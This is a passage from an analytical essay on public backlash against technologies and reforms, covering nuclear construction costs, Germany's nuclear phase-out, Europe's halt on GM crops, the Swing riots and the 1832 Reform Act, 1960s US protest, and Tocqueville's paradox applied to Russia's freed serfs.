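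*Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from the Washington think tank IFP, explains the damage with the example of a pipe that has to pass through a beam. On paper, an engineer can move the hole in a few minutes. Once the beam is in place, workers may have to cut and reinforce it on site. If the beam cannot take a hole, engineers must redesign the pipework, which may disturb finished work. Other crews may have to stop meanwhile, and a nuclear site can employ 5,000 people.

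In a 1980 survey, workers on nuclear sites reported losing 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours because of overcrowding or poor coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 hours redoing work. Builders also had little reason to economise. Nobody could say in advance what a plant would have to include, so they often worked for their costs plus a fee.

Delay also adds interest. Suppose a plant costs $4 billion to build, and the owner borrows at 8 percent and spends the money in equal amounts at the start of each year. If construction takes four years, the interest comes to about $0.9 billion. If it takes twelve years, which was typical by the mid-1970s, the interest is about $2.8 billion. The ninefold increase excludes this interest because it compares "overnight" costs, which are calculated as if a plant were built at once.

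The clearest sign that timing mattered comes from plants under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, the policy scholar Pielke reports that their median overnight cost was 2.8 times that of plants finished before the accident, and that they took 2.2 times as long to build. He suggests that regulators should have to find a substantial hazard before changing a plant's design mid-construction.

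This is as much an argument for early relief as against regulation. A strict rule that engineers know about before they start designing costs far less than the same rule imposed five years into the work. American utilities had ordered dozens of large reactors before anyone had settled what a safe one required, so the rules came when they were most expensive to follow.

### What Germany's phase-out cost

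Germany offers a way to estimate the effects of abandoning nuclear power, because a political decision closed working reactors whose economics had not changed. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning program on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and the output of individual power plants, then used it to predict each plant's hourly output with and without the closures. They used this method to separate the effects of the closures from those of changing fuel prices and the rapid construction of wind and solar plants, which a simple before-and-after comparison would have combined.

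The closures cut nuclear output by about 53 terawatt-hours a year, or 38 percent. Hard-coal plants replaced more than half of this, and most of the rest came from imports and natural gas. Wholesale electricity prices rose by about 4 percent and the power sector's carbon dioxide emissions by 13 percent. The three economists estimated that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. They valued each death at $7.9 million and each tonne of carbon dioxide at $50.

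| Effect of the phase-out | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Savings on accident risk and nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Net cost, allowing for rounding | 12.2 |

The deaths make up most of the cost and are its least certain part. As a check, Jarvis and colleagues used readings from air-pollution monitors near the plants and estimated the damage from deaths at $4.3 billion, about half as much. This method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, so it probably missed some of the harm. In the journal version two years later, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, noticeably less than in the working paper. People who quote $12 billion and 1,100 deaths are using the earlier estimates. Even the lowest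 published figure is many times the estimated saving on accidents and waste.

Stigler's theory of regulation suggests that the four companies that owned the reactors would defend them fiercely. They did oppose the policy, but they had less to lose because they also owned many coal plants. The reactors' operating profits fell by about $1.6 billion a year, while those of coal plants rose by about $0.7 billion. A tax on nuclear fuel would also have taken much of what the reactors earned. The people who breathed the extra smoke lost the most, but they were not organised.

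AI Impacts made a similar estimate for the United States, supposing that cheaper reactors replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year. Coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour and nuclear power 0.03, so the switch would save some 20,000 lives a year. Replacing natural gas instead would save about 2,000. The coal figure depends on a death rate from older European plants, and coal had fallen to about a fifth of American generation by 2022. The estimate shows that the losses were large, but it is too rough to establish whether they were closer to 2,000 or 20,000 lives a year.

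### Europe's halt on modified crops

A genetically modified (GM) crop carries genes that scientists have inserted or changed in a laboratory, for example to make maize produce its own insecticide. Activists in Europe had questioned the safety of these crops since the 1980s, but few people took an interest. In March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that meat from cattle with "mad cow" disease had probably given people a fatal brain illness. The first American shipments of GM soybeans arrived in Europe the same year, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep called Dolly.

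Although neither the cattle disease nor the sheep involved modified crops, the beef scandal had taught people to distrust officials who said food was safe. Newspapers began to write about "Frankenfoods". Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33 to 51 percent in Britain, from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece.

Greenpeace and other environmental groups campaigned against modified crops alongside consumer organisations, churches and farmers. Their protests were small compared with the German marches against nuclear power, but activists designed them to attract cameras, and some undressed at the World Food Summit in Rome. Monsanto, the American company that sold many of the seeds, spent about $5 million on a European advertising campaign in 1998, to little effect.

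Shops gave in to the backlash before the European Union did. The British frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and the big supermarkets followed within about a year. The modified crops on sale helped farmers control weeds and insects, but they made food no tastier and barely cheaper for shoppers, so a GM-free label cost a retailer little and might attract worried customers.

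Governments also had an easy way to act. Several banned crops the EU had already approved, and after October 1998 the EU stopped approving new ones. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until there were rules for labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain. Together they had enough votes to do so. The EU had a moratorium in practice, though it never passed a law imposing one. It adopted the labelling and tracing rules in 2003 and ended the moratorium in May 2004 by approving a GM sweetcorn for import.

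By then the United States, Canada and Argentina, which exported modified crops, had complained to the World Trade Organization. Its panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay" in deciding applications, and that six countries had banned approved crops without an adequate scientific risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. The ruling had little effect on farming, because supermarkets could still refuse to stock GM food even if a trade court made governments process applications.

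The EU lets farmers plant one genetically modified (GM) crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810 that it first approved in 1998. Nearly all of it grows in Spain. A 2015 law allows member states to refuse cultivation without giving a scientific reason, and seventeen used it to keep GM crops off all or most of their land. European farmers grew roughly 0.1 million hectares of GM crops in 2018, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Yet the EU has approved dozens of GM crops for import, and its farmers feed their animals millions of tonnes of GM soya every year. Meat and milk from those animals need no GM label. The backlash nearly ended the cultivation that people could see in fields, but large imports of GM feed continued without their noticing.

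Estimates of what Europe lost are much less precise than those for German nuclear power. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies from around the world and found that, on average, GM crops had raised yields by 22 percent and cut pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger in poor countries than in rich ones, so Europe, with its high yields and milder insect problems, would probably have gained less. Some of the harm may have fallen outside Europe. Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a hunger crisis in 2002, citing safety concerns, and African governments also worried about losing sales to Europe. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States, blaming a lack of acceptance in Europe, and nobody knows what it would have developed for European farmers if it had stayed.

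### Other reasons why reactors became expensive

The link between public anger and lost benefits is easy to see in Italy and Germany, where voters or ministers chose to close the nuclear plants, but much harder to establish in the United States. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* accuses progressive supporters of nuclear power of denying that regulation had any significant effect on costs. The evidence indicates that regulation did raise costs significantly, but that other factors also contributed.

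In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design did not lower costs, and the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four standard designs they studied. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the cost increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and administration.

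They then studied the containment building, the thick shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. About 30 percent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 came directly from safety inspections and quality checks that interfered with the work. Design changes accounted for roughly as much, and much of the rest came from workers becoming less productive for reasons such as missing materials and poor morale. IFP applies the 30 percent to whole plants, but the study measured it only for the containment building, whose direct costs are 3 or 4 percent of the total, so the share for a whole plant could be higher or lower. A 1980 study, which IFP also cites, found that new regulation raised the cost of a plant by 176 percent between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s.

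Demand for electricity also mattered. American consumption grew about 7 percent a year until the 1973 oil crisis, then much more slowly, leaving utilities with more power stations on order than they needed. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978. All those orders came before Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot have been the only reason for the collapse. High interest rates made the remaining projects harder to finance.

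The two new reactors at Vogtle cost about $35 billion, although they did not face a public revolt on the scale of the 1970s. MIT Climate quotes the nuclear engineer Jacopo Buongiorno, who blames a design that nobody had built in America before and a "very unwise rush" to start before the detailed plans were complete. Because the plant was nuclear, cautious regulators then had to review each change, which made the builders' mistake more expensive but did not cause it.

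France and South Korea show that reactor costs do not have to rise nearly as fast as they did in the United States. France built 34 reactors to one design, usually taking 65 to 90 months for each, and costs rose only modestly within that series. South Korea's newest reactors cost about 40 percent less than its first, according to Pielke, though the figures come from the utility and nobody has audited them independently. Each country relied on a single state-controlled company, while American utilities bought dozens of designs from four competing suppliers, for reasons unrelated to public anger.

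Some of the new American rules also corrected errors. In the early 1960s, a power company wanted to build a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, close to the San Andreas Fault. Local people objected, and the company gave up in 1964 after government experts raised concerns about earthquakes. The protesters drew attention to a danger that, according to IFP, nobody had previously taken into account when designing nuclear plants. AI Impacts says it does not know whether activists drove up costs on purpose or regulators had no reason to care whether anyone built new plants.

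### Paying to avoid a risk

A defender of Germany's nuclear phase-out could accept every number in the study and still think the country was entitled to choose it, because people often pay extra to avoid risks. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out, four years after it began to raise their electricity bills.

A rough calculation shows how much extra they were paying. Japanese researchers have put the cost of Fukushima at between $330 billion and $750 billion. The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of about 20,000 years and have had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have such an accident about once in a thousand years, so even the higher cost averages $0.75 billion a year. That is almost four times the figure that Jarvis and colleagues used for accidents and waste together, but still far less than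 €3 billion. To choose the phase-out on cost alone, voters would have had to believe that German reactors were several times more dangerous than the world average.

But cost may not be the right test, because an economist's average leaves out two concerns. Someone may reasonably think it worse for a whole district to lose its towns and farms than for the same number of people to suffer equal losses in scattered places. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes around Fukushima, although the Japanese government has attributed only one death to radiation. People may also distrust a company's account of its own safety, as Japanese residents had good reason to do by 2011.

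This reply is strongest when voters know what they are giving up. In *Out of phase*, Deschenes (2022) doubts that Germans knew, because a reactor accident is visible and frightening, while nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. The timing of another change in opinion supports this doubt. In April 2023, after the war in Ukraine had driven up energy prices, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found 59 percent of Germans opposed to closing the last reactors. The accident risk had not changed, but the cost of giving up nuclear power had become visible.

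Germany was also adding large amounts of wind and solar power, which it could have used to replace its coal plants first and its reactors later. That would have respected the public's wish to end nuclear power while avoiding many of the deaths. Because the anger was directed at one technology, politicians had no reason to consider which plants to close first.

### How far abandonment can be reversed

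Giving up a technology temporarily is less serious if a country can easily reverse the decision. Several countries have been trying to reverse theirs on nuclear power. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in May 2025, and South Korea has dropped its own phase-out. In October 2025 Italy's government approved a bill to bring nuclear power back, 38 years after the first referendum. Even the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money, may return. Its owner agreed in 2024 to reopen it and sell the electricity to Microsoft for its data centres. Data centres now face a backlash of their own, and their demand for power is helping to revive the nuclear industry. In a May 2026 Gallup survey cited by Platformer, 71 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, compared with 53 percent who opposed a nuclear plant.

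Other phase-outs remain in place. Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025. A majority voted to restart it in a referendum that August, but too few people voted in favour for the result to count. Spain is officially scheduled to close its reactors between 2027 and 2035, although the owners of Almaraz, the first plant due to close, asked in late 2025 to keep it open until 2030. Switzerland has no closing dates for its existing reactors, but its voters banned new ones in 2017, and in 2025 the government proposed lifting that ban. In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the phase-out a mistake, but the owners are dismantling the plants.

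Changing the law does not bring back the people who knew how to do the work. When construction at Vogtle began, American companies had built almost no reactors for thirty years, and inexperienced workers and untested suppliers contributed to its overruns. The second new reactor cost less to build than the first, so the skills can be regained, but relearning them is expensive. Italy's 2008 attempt to revive nuclear power was instead interrupted by a second accident before any new reactor was built.

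European policy on modified crops has been slower to change. The halt on approvals ended in 2004, but cultivation never recovered. A newer technique, gene editing, can alter a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the strict rules for GM crops also covered gene-edited ones. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to exempt edited plants from most of those rules if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers would not qualify. The new rules were to apply two years after the law entered into force, so European farmers could not expect to plant gene-edited crops under them before 2028, ten years after the court's ruling.

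## Does disorder win concessions, or does peaceful pressure?

Opponents of nuclear power and modified crops relied mainly on marches, elections, referendums and pressure on supermarkets. English farm labourers in 1830 could use almost none of these. They could not vote, no union represented them, and farmers were free to buy machines that took away the labourers' winter work. Between 1830 and 1832, labourers burned haystacks, broke machines and demanded money or higher wages in more than 3,000 incidents. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) describes this as the largest wave of unrest in English history. The riots were named after Captain Swing, an invented avenger whose signature appeared on threatening letters to farmers, clergymen and landowners.

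In June 1832 Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, the first major change to its electoral rules in nearly two centuries. The Swing riots are a good test of the revolutionary-pressure view because people with little power except to cause disorder rose up, and a large concession followed. That sequence alone doesn't show whether the riots won the concession or whether it helped the rioters.

### Threshing machines and winter work

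Threshing loosens grain from its husk. Labourers did it by hand with a jointed stick called a flail. It gave them work when farms had little else for them to do, and provided up to half of their winter income. One landowner described a parish near Canterbury with 23 barns and no machines, where at least fifteen men could find threshing work until May.

Andrew Meikle invented the first threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, but farmers bought more of them after 1810 as prices fell. One worker with a horse-driven machine could thresh about as much as five workers by hand, and one with a water-driven machine as much as ten. The machines created few skilled jobs for the men they displaced, because farmers ran them with horses, women and boys. In 1834 winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher in places where the machines had spread, but summer unemployment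 was no different.

The labourers had other reasons to be angry. Harvests had been poor, Irish migrants were competing for work, and enclosure, which turned common land into private farms, had taken away the land where many families grazed a cow or a few sheep. A royal commission in 1834 blamed low wages and unemployment for 300 of the 410 cases it considered, and agitators or beer shops for the rest. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues argued in 2015 that later writers had greatly exaggerated the labourers' fear of machinery.

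### How far the machines caused the riots

Caprettini and Voth located threshing machines by searching 60 regional newspapers published between January 1800 and July 1830. They found 549 advertisements that offered a farm with a threshing machine or named a manufacturer's customers. They added machines from official farming surveys and compared the locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of the parishes with no known machine and in 26.1 percent of those with at least one.

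This comparison could understate the machines' effect, because some farmers may have gone without machines for fear of a riot. It could also overstate the effect if something else about a parish attracted both machines and riots. The two economists therefore used differences in soil, which affected machine buying but had no other connection with unrest.

Early threshing machines paid for themselves only on wheat. English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, which was hard to work, and so had less use for a machine there. After allowing for population and other differences, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, dividing one figure by the other gives the effect of a single machine:

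0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots.

That number is surprisingly high, given that the average parish had 0.3 riots, but it should not be taken literally because newspapers missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these parishes, or about one in nine, had appeared in the advertisements. If this ratio holds generally, each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, and a real machine caused about 0.7 riots. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 3 to 10 riots per recorded machine.

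The method would fail if heavy clay influenced riots in some other way. Before 1830, parishes on heavy soil had been about as peaceful as the others, and they had similar populations, occupations and spending on poor relief. A bad harvest is harder to rule out, because it might have hurt wheat-growing districts most. But in an earlier policy brief, *Rage against the machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2018) reported that within broadly similar farming districts, riots were more common where streams could drive threshing machines. A bad harvest would not explain that pattern. The evidence is therefore strong that the machines were an important cause of the riots, though the size of their effect remains uncertain.

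Even so, almost three quarters of the parishes with a known machine had no riot. One reason was that some labourers who lost their threshing work could walk to a town and look for another job. In the half of parishes closest to England's manufacturing centres, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. Enclosure strengthened the link, because a family that had lost its grazing had no other income when the threshing stopped. Caprettini and Voth had too few parishes to use the soil method for these comparisons, so they call the results suggestive.

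The 2018 brief also found that the link between machines and riots was weaker in parishes that gave more generous poor relief. This would support the relief-valve view, since money for displaced workers seems to have reduced unrest without any limit on the machines. But the published article does not report this finding, so it should carry less weight than the finding about jobs.

The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread along the main roads, driven by hardship and by labourers seeing or hearing what others had done. The spread by example fits Aya and Tilly's emphasis on people's ability to act together. The government sent troops, and special courts passed 252 death sentences, most of which the authorities later commuted.

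### The election of 1831

The government had few votes to win or lose over the labourers' wages. At most 3 percent of the English population could vote. Large landowners and other patrons effectively chose many members of Parliament (MPs), and most of the new industrial cities had no MPs of their own. The typical constituency was a small market town surrounded by farms, so its voters were well placed to see the riots.

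The Whigs took office under Earl Grey in November 1830. They wanted to give seats to the industrial cities and votes to more property owners, which the Tories opposed. Grey's Reform Bill, which Macaulay had spoken for, passed its main House of Commons vote in March 1831 by a majority of one. Grey then called an election, which became in effect a referendum on the bill.

In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) mapped 2,818 Swing riots and counted how many occurred within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies, finding an average of 9.4. They then tested whether nearby riots helped the Whigs and their few Radical allies, whose share of English seats rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831.

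They estimated the effect in three main ways. First, they used a regression to compare constituencies, controlling for past voting, patronage, occupations and other differences. Second, they compared places that had more than one riot nearby with similar places that had one or none. Third, they used walking time from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where the riots began. Places a short walk from Sevenoaks had more riots, but walking time should not have affected voting in any other way once links to London and local farming were controlled for.

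| Method | Estimated effect on the reformers' share of seats | Implied average gain across England |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.47 points for each nearby riot | About 4 points |
| Matching | About 14 points for more than one nearby riot | About 11 points |
| Distance from Sevenoaks | 2.5 points for each nearby riot | About 24 points |

The distance method attributes more than the reformers' entire gain to the riots. That can be right only if the reformers would have lost substantial ground without them, and the estimate is more likely too high. Aidt and Franck say the regression estimate accounts for about half of the gain, but 0.47 points per riot multiplied by 9.4 riots is closer to a third.

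The paper's boldest conclusion, that the reformers would not have won their majority without the violence, depends on the larger estimates of the riots' effect. If the riots added 11 points, the reformers would have taken about 46 percent of English seats without them, but if the riots added only 4, the reformers would still have taken about 52 percent.

The evidence that the riots had some effect is stronger. The riots did not predict Whig success in 1826, 1830 or 1835, so they were not simply happening in Whig territory. Earlier food and labour riots did not predict the 1831 result either. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away made no difference, which suggests that voters reacted to nearby riots.

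These voters had little sympathy with the rioters, and many of them employed farm labourers. Aidt and Franck think the voters feared that radical politicians might make allies of the labourers. Giving the vote to more of the middle class would isolate the radicals, as Macaulay had hoped. This is close to the threat-of-revolution model, except that voters felt threatened as well as rulers.

But the Whig leaders had wanted reform before the riots. In November 1830 Grey told the House of Lords that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". He was acting on the relief-valve view, while many of the voters who gave him a majority seem to have responded to revolutionary pressure. Aidt and Franck believe Parliament would eventually have reformed itself without the riots, but not in 1832.

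### The vote of 22 March 1831

The same two economists reached a different conclusion when they studied the earlier vote in the Commons. The bill passed by 302 to 301, so one supporter changing sides would have defeated it. Party explains most of the votes, but 37 English Tories supported the bill and eight English Whigs opposed it.

*What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) tests whether protests in an MP's county, or petitions from his constituency, made him more likely to support the bill than his party and local circumstances would suggest. The protest data come from a catalogue of 2,726 events that researchers under Charles Tilly compiled from London periodicals. About a fifth of the protests involved violence.

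Aidt and Franck found that peaceful campaigning won MPs' votes for the reform bill. An extra 10,000 people at meetings or demonstrations for reform raised an MP's chance of voting for the bill by 2.5 percentage points, and petitions for reform also raised it. The Swing riots had no detectable effect. An extra 10,000 people in violent urban protests raised the chance by 24 percentage points, but when Aidt and Franck included all these pressures in one calculation, only the meetings, demonstrations and petitions for reform had a statistically significant effect.

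The 24-point figure greatly exaggerates the influence of urban violence, because few counties had anywhere near 10,000 violent protesters. A fairer comparison is how many more English MPs would have supported the bill if all of them had faced a fairly high level of one kind of pressure instead of a fairly low level. Violent urban protest would have won over about eight to eleven MPs, petitions about ten and reform meetings about three. Any one of these gains would have been enough to decide the vote. The case for ranking peaceful pressure above urban violence therefore depends on the combined calculation, which is difficult because cities often had both.

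MPs also acted in their own interest. The bill gave the counties more seats and extended the vote there to tenants whom landlords could influence. County MPs were 27 percentage points more likely to support it than otherwise similar MPs. Much of the concession was therefore a bargain within the elite.

### Why riots moved voters but not MPs

The two studies can both be right because they concern different people. The MPs who voted in March 1831 had won their seats before the riots reached their peak, and many spent the winter in London. They had read about burning haystacks, but most had not seen one. City violence was closer to them, and a city crowd could threaten the government. The voters in the market towns lived beside the farms, and the 2015 study found that distance from the riots strongly affected them.

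Petitions in favour of reform show the reverse pattern. They influenced MPs, who received them, but had no detectable effect on how many reformers a constituency elected in 1831. An MP could learn from a petition that respectable people in his constituency wanted the bill, while a voter in a small town probably already knew what his neighbours thought.

The bill needed both groups. If it had lost in March, Grey would have had no approved bill to campaign on, and without the new majority its opponents in the Commons could have dismantled it. Peaceful campaigning helped it pass the vote, and fear of the labourers helped its supporters win the election. Someone who studied only one of these stages could conclude that peaceful pressure wins concessions or that disorder does, depending on the stage.

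Neither study measures what moved the House of Lords, which rejected the bill later in 1831. When Grey offered to resign the following May, unrest broke out in industrial towns, with at least some support from organised middle-class reformers such as the Birmingham Political Union. The king then promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill if necessary, and the Tory lords gave way. The pressure combined organisation and disorder, so it is hard to say what either would have achieved alone.

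Investors seem to have believed the threat was real. Aidt and Franck cite a finding by the political scientists Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt that the interest rate on British government bonds rose during the unrest before the Act and fell immediately after it passed.

### The American protests of the 1960s

Fear helped the reformers in 1831, but it can also help opponents of reform. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He argues that people with little power can use protest to get newspapers and television to cover an issue, and so bring it to the majority's attention. What the protesters do affects whether reporters present the story as one about rights or about order.

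The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent in mid-1963. By August 1967, after several summers of riots, about 41 percent named a problem that Wasow classes as "social control", such as crime or disorder.

The Democratic share of the presidential vote also rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in counties near nonviolent protests. Wasow used rainfall to isolate the effect of violent protests on the 1968 election, because rain keeps people off the streets but a wet day months before an election should not otherwise affect how they vote. He estimates that the violence moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, enough to elect Richard Nixon, who had campaigned on law and order. That range is wide, and because the election was so close, whether the violence decided it may depend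 on where in the range the true figure lies.

Nonviolent protests drew the most favourable attention when police or white vigilantes attacked the protesters. The public saw plenty of violence but could see that the protesters had not started it, so his results do not show that reform needs a calm country. These protests were also meant to disrupt daily life, so "peaceful pressure" here is more forceful than a petition.

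Wasow cites a cross-country study by Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, which found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Part of this gap may arise because people turn to violence where success is already unlikely. Wasow also cites William Gamson's 1975 finding that American protest groups that used violence did better than those that did not. Gamson's cases ended in 1945, before most households had a television, and he suspected that violence worked only where the public was willing to excuse it.

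Officials and voters can also respond to the same riots in opposite ways. Piven and Cloward credited the riots with an expansion of welfare, and the sociologist John Skrentny found that the sense of crisis made white business and political leaders more willing to support affirmative action. Other studies found that governments spent more on police. Frightened officials may therefore offer the rioters' neighbourhoods both money and more policing, while voters elsewhere choose a president who promises only more policing.

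### Los Angeles in 1992

In April 1992, a riot began in Los Angeles after a jury acquitted police officers who had been filmed beating Rodney King, a black motorist. According to Wasow's summary, a 2019 study by Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that the riot mobilised some voters and produced a liberal shift on certain education ballot measures.

This result shows that riots don't always push voters to the right, but it does not contradict Wasow's finding about 1968. People in Los Angeles were voting on local conditions they might connect with the riot, whereas in 1968 the whole country was choosing a president and most white voters had seen the riots only on television. Enos has advised caution about drawing lessons from the earlier period, telling the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial tension was then near its peak for the century and that the destruction was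 far greater than in more recent unrest.

The choices voters had probably mattered too. In 1831, frightened English voters could support the Whigs, who had sent troops against the rioters but also promised reform, while frightened Americans in 1968 could vote for Nixon, who promised order but did not promise further civil rights laws. Aidt and Franck tested whether toughness had helped the Whigs and found mixed results. The Whigs did better where courts had given rioters harsher sentences, but worse in counties where the government had set up special courts to try them.

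The electorate was also much smaller in 1831. English voters were a propertied minority who could reduce the danger to themselves by sharing some power with the next group down. Where almost every adult can vote, a movement that frightens people may be frightening the majority whose votes it needs. The revolutionary-pressure view therefore applies less well to modern democracies, although it can still apply to officials or companies who fear disruption more than they fear voters.

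### What the rioters won

The Great Reform Act did not give farm labourers the vote. It enlarged the electorate from between 2 and 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent, mostly by adding people with more property. Parliament also did not restrict threshing machines in response to the riots. In 1834 the reformed Parliament rewrote the poor laws, a change that Aidt and Franck list among those that favoured the existing elite.

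The rioters therefore helped to win a general reform for other people. Los Angeles was similar, because the jury's verdict on the police set off the riot but the measured gain was in support for education. Disorder can convince those in power that they must concede something, but they still choose what to concede and to whom. They have good reason to choose people who are easier to satisfy, or more useful as allies, than the rioters.

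The riots could also have limited threshing machines without a law, by making farmers afraid to buy them. The working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017) reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas the riots had affected. Their 2018 brief added that farmers in these areas avoided other new machines as well as threshers, and that after 1830, but not before, parishes further from the violence produced more patents than those closer to it. If these results are right, the rioters achieved by intimidation a limit on machines that Parliament would not give them, but they also discouraged inventions that might have done labourers no harm.

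But the published article does not include this finding. The abstract of a December 2019 manuscript, also called *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2019), replaces the claim about adoption and patents with a result about enclosure. The 2020 article reports no result on adoption or patents. The economists may have cut the finding for space, since the journal publishes short papers, so the omission does not show that they found a mistake. Still, people who cite the research for the claim that riots held back technology for decades are relying on an earlier version, and the published article does not support that claim.

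The 2020 article does offer weaker evidence that farmers considered how labourers would react. It treats fear of protest as a plausible reason for not buying machines, and mentions an Oxfordshire farmer who had so many men needing work that he had them dig with spades instead of using a plough. One farmer's decision doesn't show how common this was.

Stopping a particular machine or building can require much less power than changing the law. A labourer who wanted fewer threshing machines in his parish had to deter only a handful of farmers, whereas a national limit needed a majority in a Parliament of landowners. The protesters at Wyhl had the same advantage, along with much wider public support. Minnesota's farmers also had a single target but failed to stop their power line.

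## Does a concession calm anger or invite more?

The ministers who widened the vote in 1832 expected the reform to calm the country, and the relief-valve view depends on such expectations being right. But Alexis de Tocqueville, a French politician and historian, argued in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856) that a bad government is usually in most danger when it begins to reform itself.

Tocqueville's evidence came from France before 1789. The country had grown richer under Louis XVI, whose ministers had tried to make taxes and forced labour on the roads less oppressive. Yet the Revolution found its strongest support around Paris, where peasants already had more freedom and security than in most of France. It met fierce resistance in Brittany and near the mouth of the Loire, where the old order had changed least. Tocqueville argued that people put up with a hardship while it seems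 inevitable, but that once a government removes one abuse, the others start to look like somebody's choice.

The regional comparison is only suggestive. Paris was also the capital, with printers, clubs and a large population that depended on bread, and the harvest of 1788 had failed. But the argument about rising expectations does not depend on France. *The Tocqueville Paradox* (Finkel and Gehlbach, 2018) models how a reform reduces people's grievances if it leaves them better off, but also raises their expectations, so that they resent getting less than they expected. This resentment is most likely when a government entrusts the reform to local people who profit from the old arrangement.

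A simplified version with invented numbers shows how people can gain from a reform and still be angrier. Suppose a peasant farms 10 acres. The government promises him 20, but the local landowner lets him have only 14. He has gained 4 acres and is 6 short of the promise. Let o be his old holding, p the promised one and d the one he gets, and let w be how much a missing acre angers him compared with how much an extra acre pleases him. The reform makes him angrier if

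w(p − d) > d − o.

Here he is angrier if 6w > 4, which means w is more than two thirds. If the government had promised only 14 acres, getting 14 would have pleased him.

If the government instead promises 30 acres, and the landowner feels enough pressure to give up 18, the peasant gains 8 acres but is 12 short. If w is 1, the shortfall outweighs the gain by 4 acres, compared with 2 under the smaller promise. In a later version of their model, Finkel and Gehlbach similarly find that when local interests control a reform, a more ambitious promise makes them deliver more but also makes rebellion more likely.

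### Russia's freed serfs

Tsar Alexander II wanted to free Russia's serfs partly to prevent a revolt. In 1856 he told the Moscow nobility that the government should abolish serfdom before the serfs did so themselves. Serfs had to work a noble's fields or pay him dues, and the noble could flog or sell them. The tsar's manifesto of 19 February 1861 gave them personal freedom at once, but most of the land they farmed still belonged to the landowners. If a landowner agreed to sell, the former serfs could buy the land through the state, paying over 49 years. Otherwise they had to keep paying or working to use it.

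In *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (2015), Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen chose to study the 1861 reform because it should have been an easy case for the theory that concessions prevent unrest. The peasants mainly wanted land, and written charters would fix each estate's terms for years, making the concession harder to take back. They coded 3,615 disturbances in 45 provinces between 1851 and 1871, using a chronicle that Soviet historians had compiled from archives. They then compared serfs with peasants on state or royal land, whom the reform did not directly affect. If bad harvests or better record-keeping had caused a rise in reported unrest, the rise should have appeared in both groups.

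In 1861 and 1862, serfs' refusals to work, pay or accept the new terms rose by 720 percent, from a little over one a year in a typical province to more than nine. Theft and violence among them roughly quadrupled. Neither kind of disturbance changed significantly among other peasants. The government used more than 80 regiments to restore order.

Officials began reporting on peasants more often in 1858, which might have inflated the later figures. But when Finkel and colleagues compared 1861 and 1862 with just the previous three years, the increase was only about a fifth smaller. It also appeared in the records of the political police, who had been active throughout.

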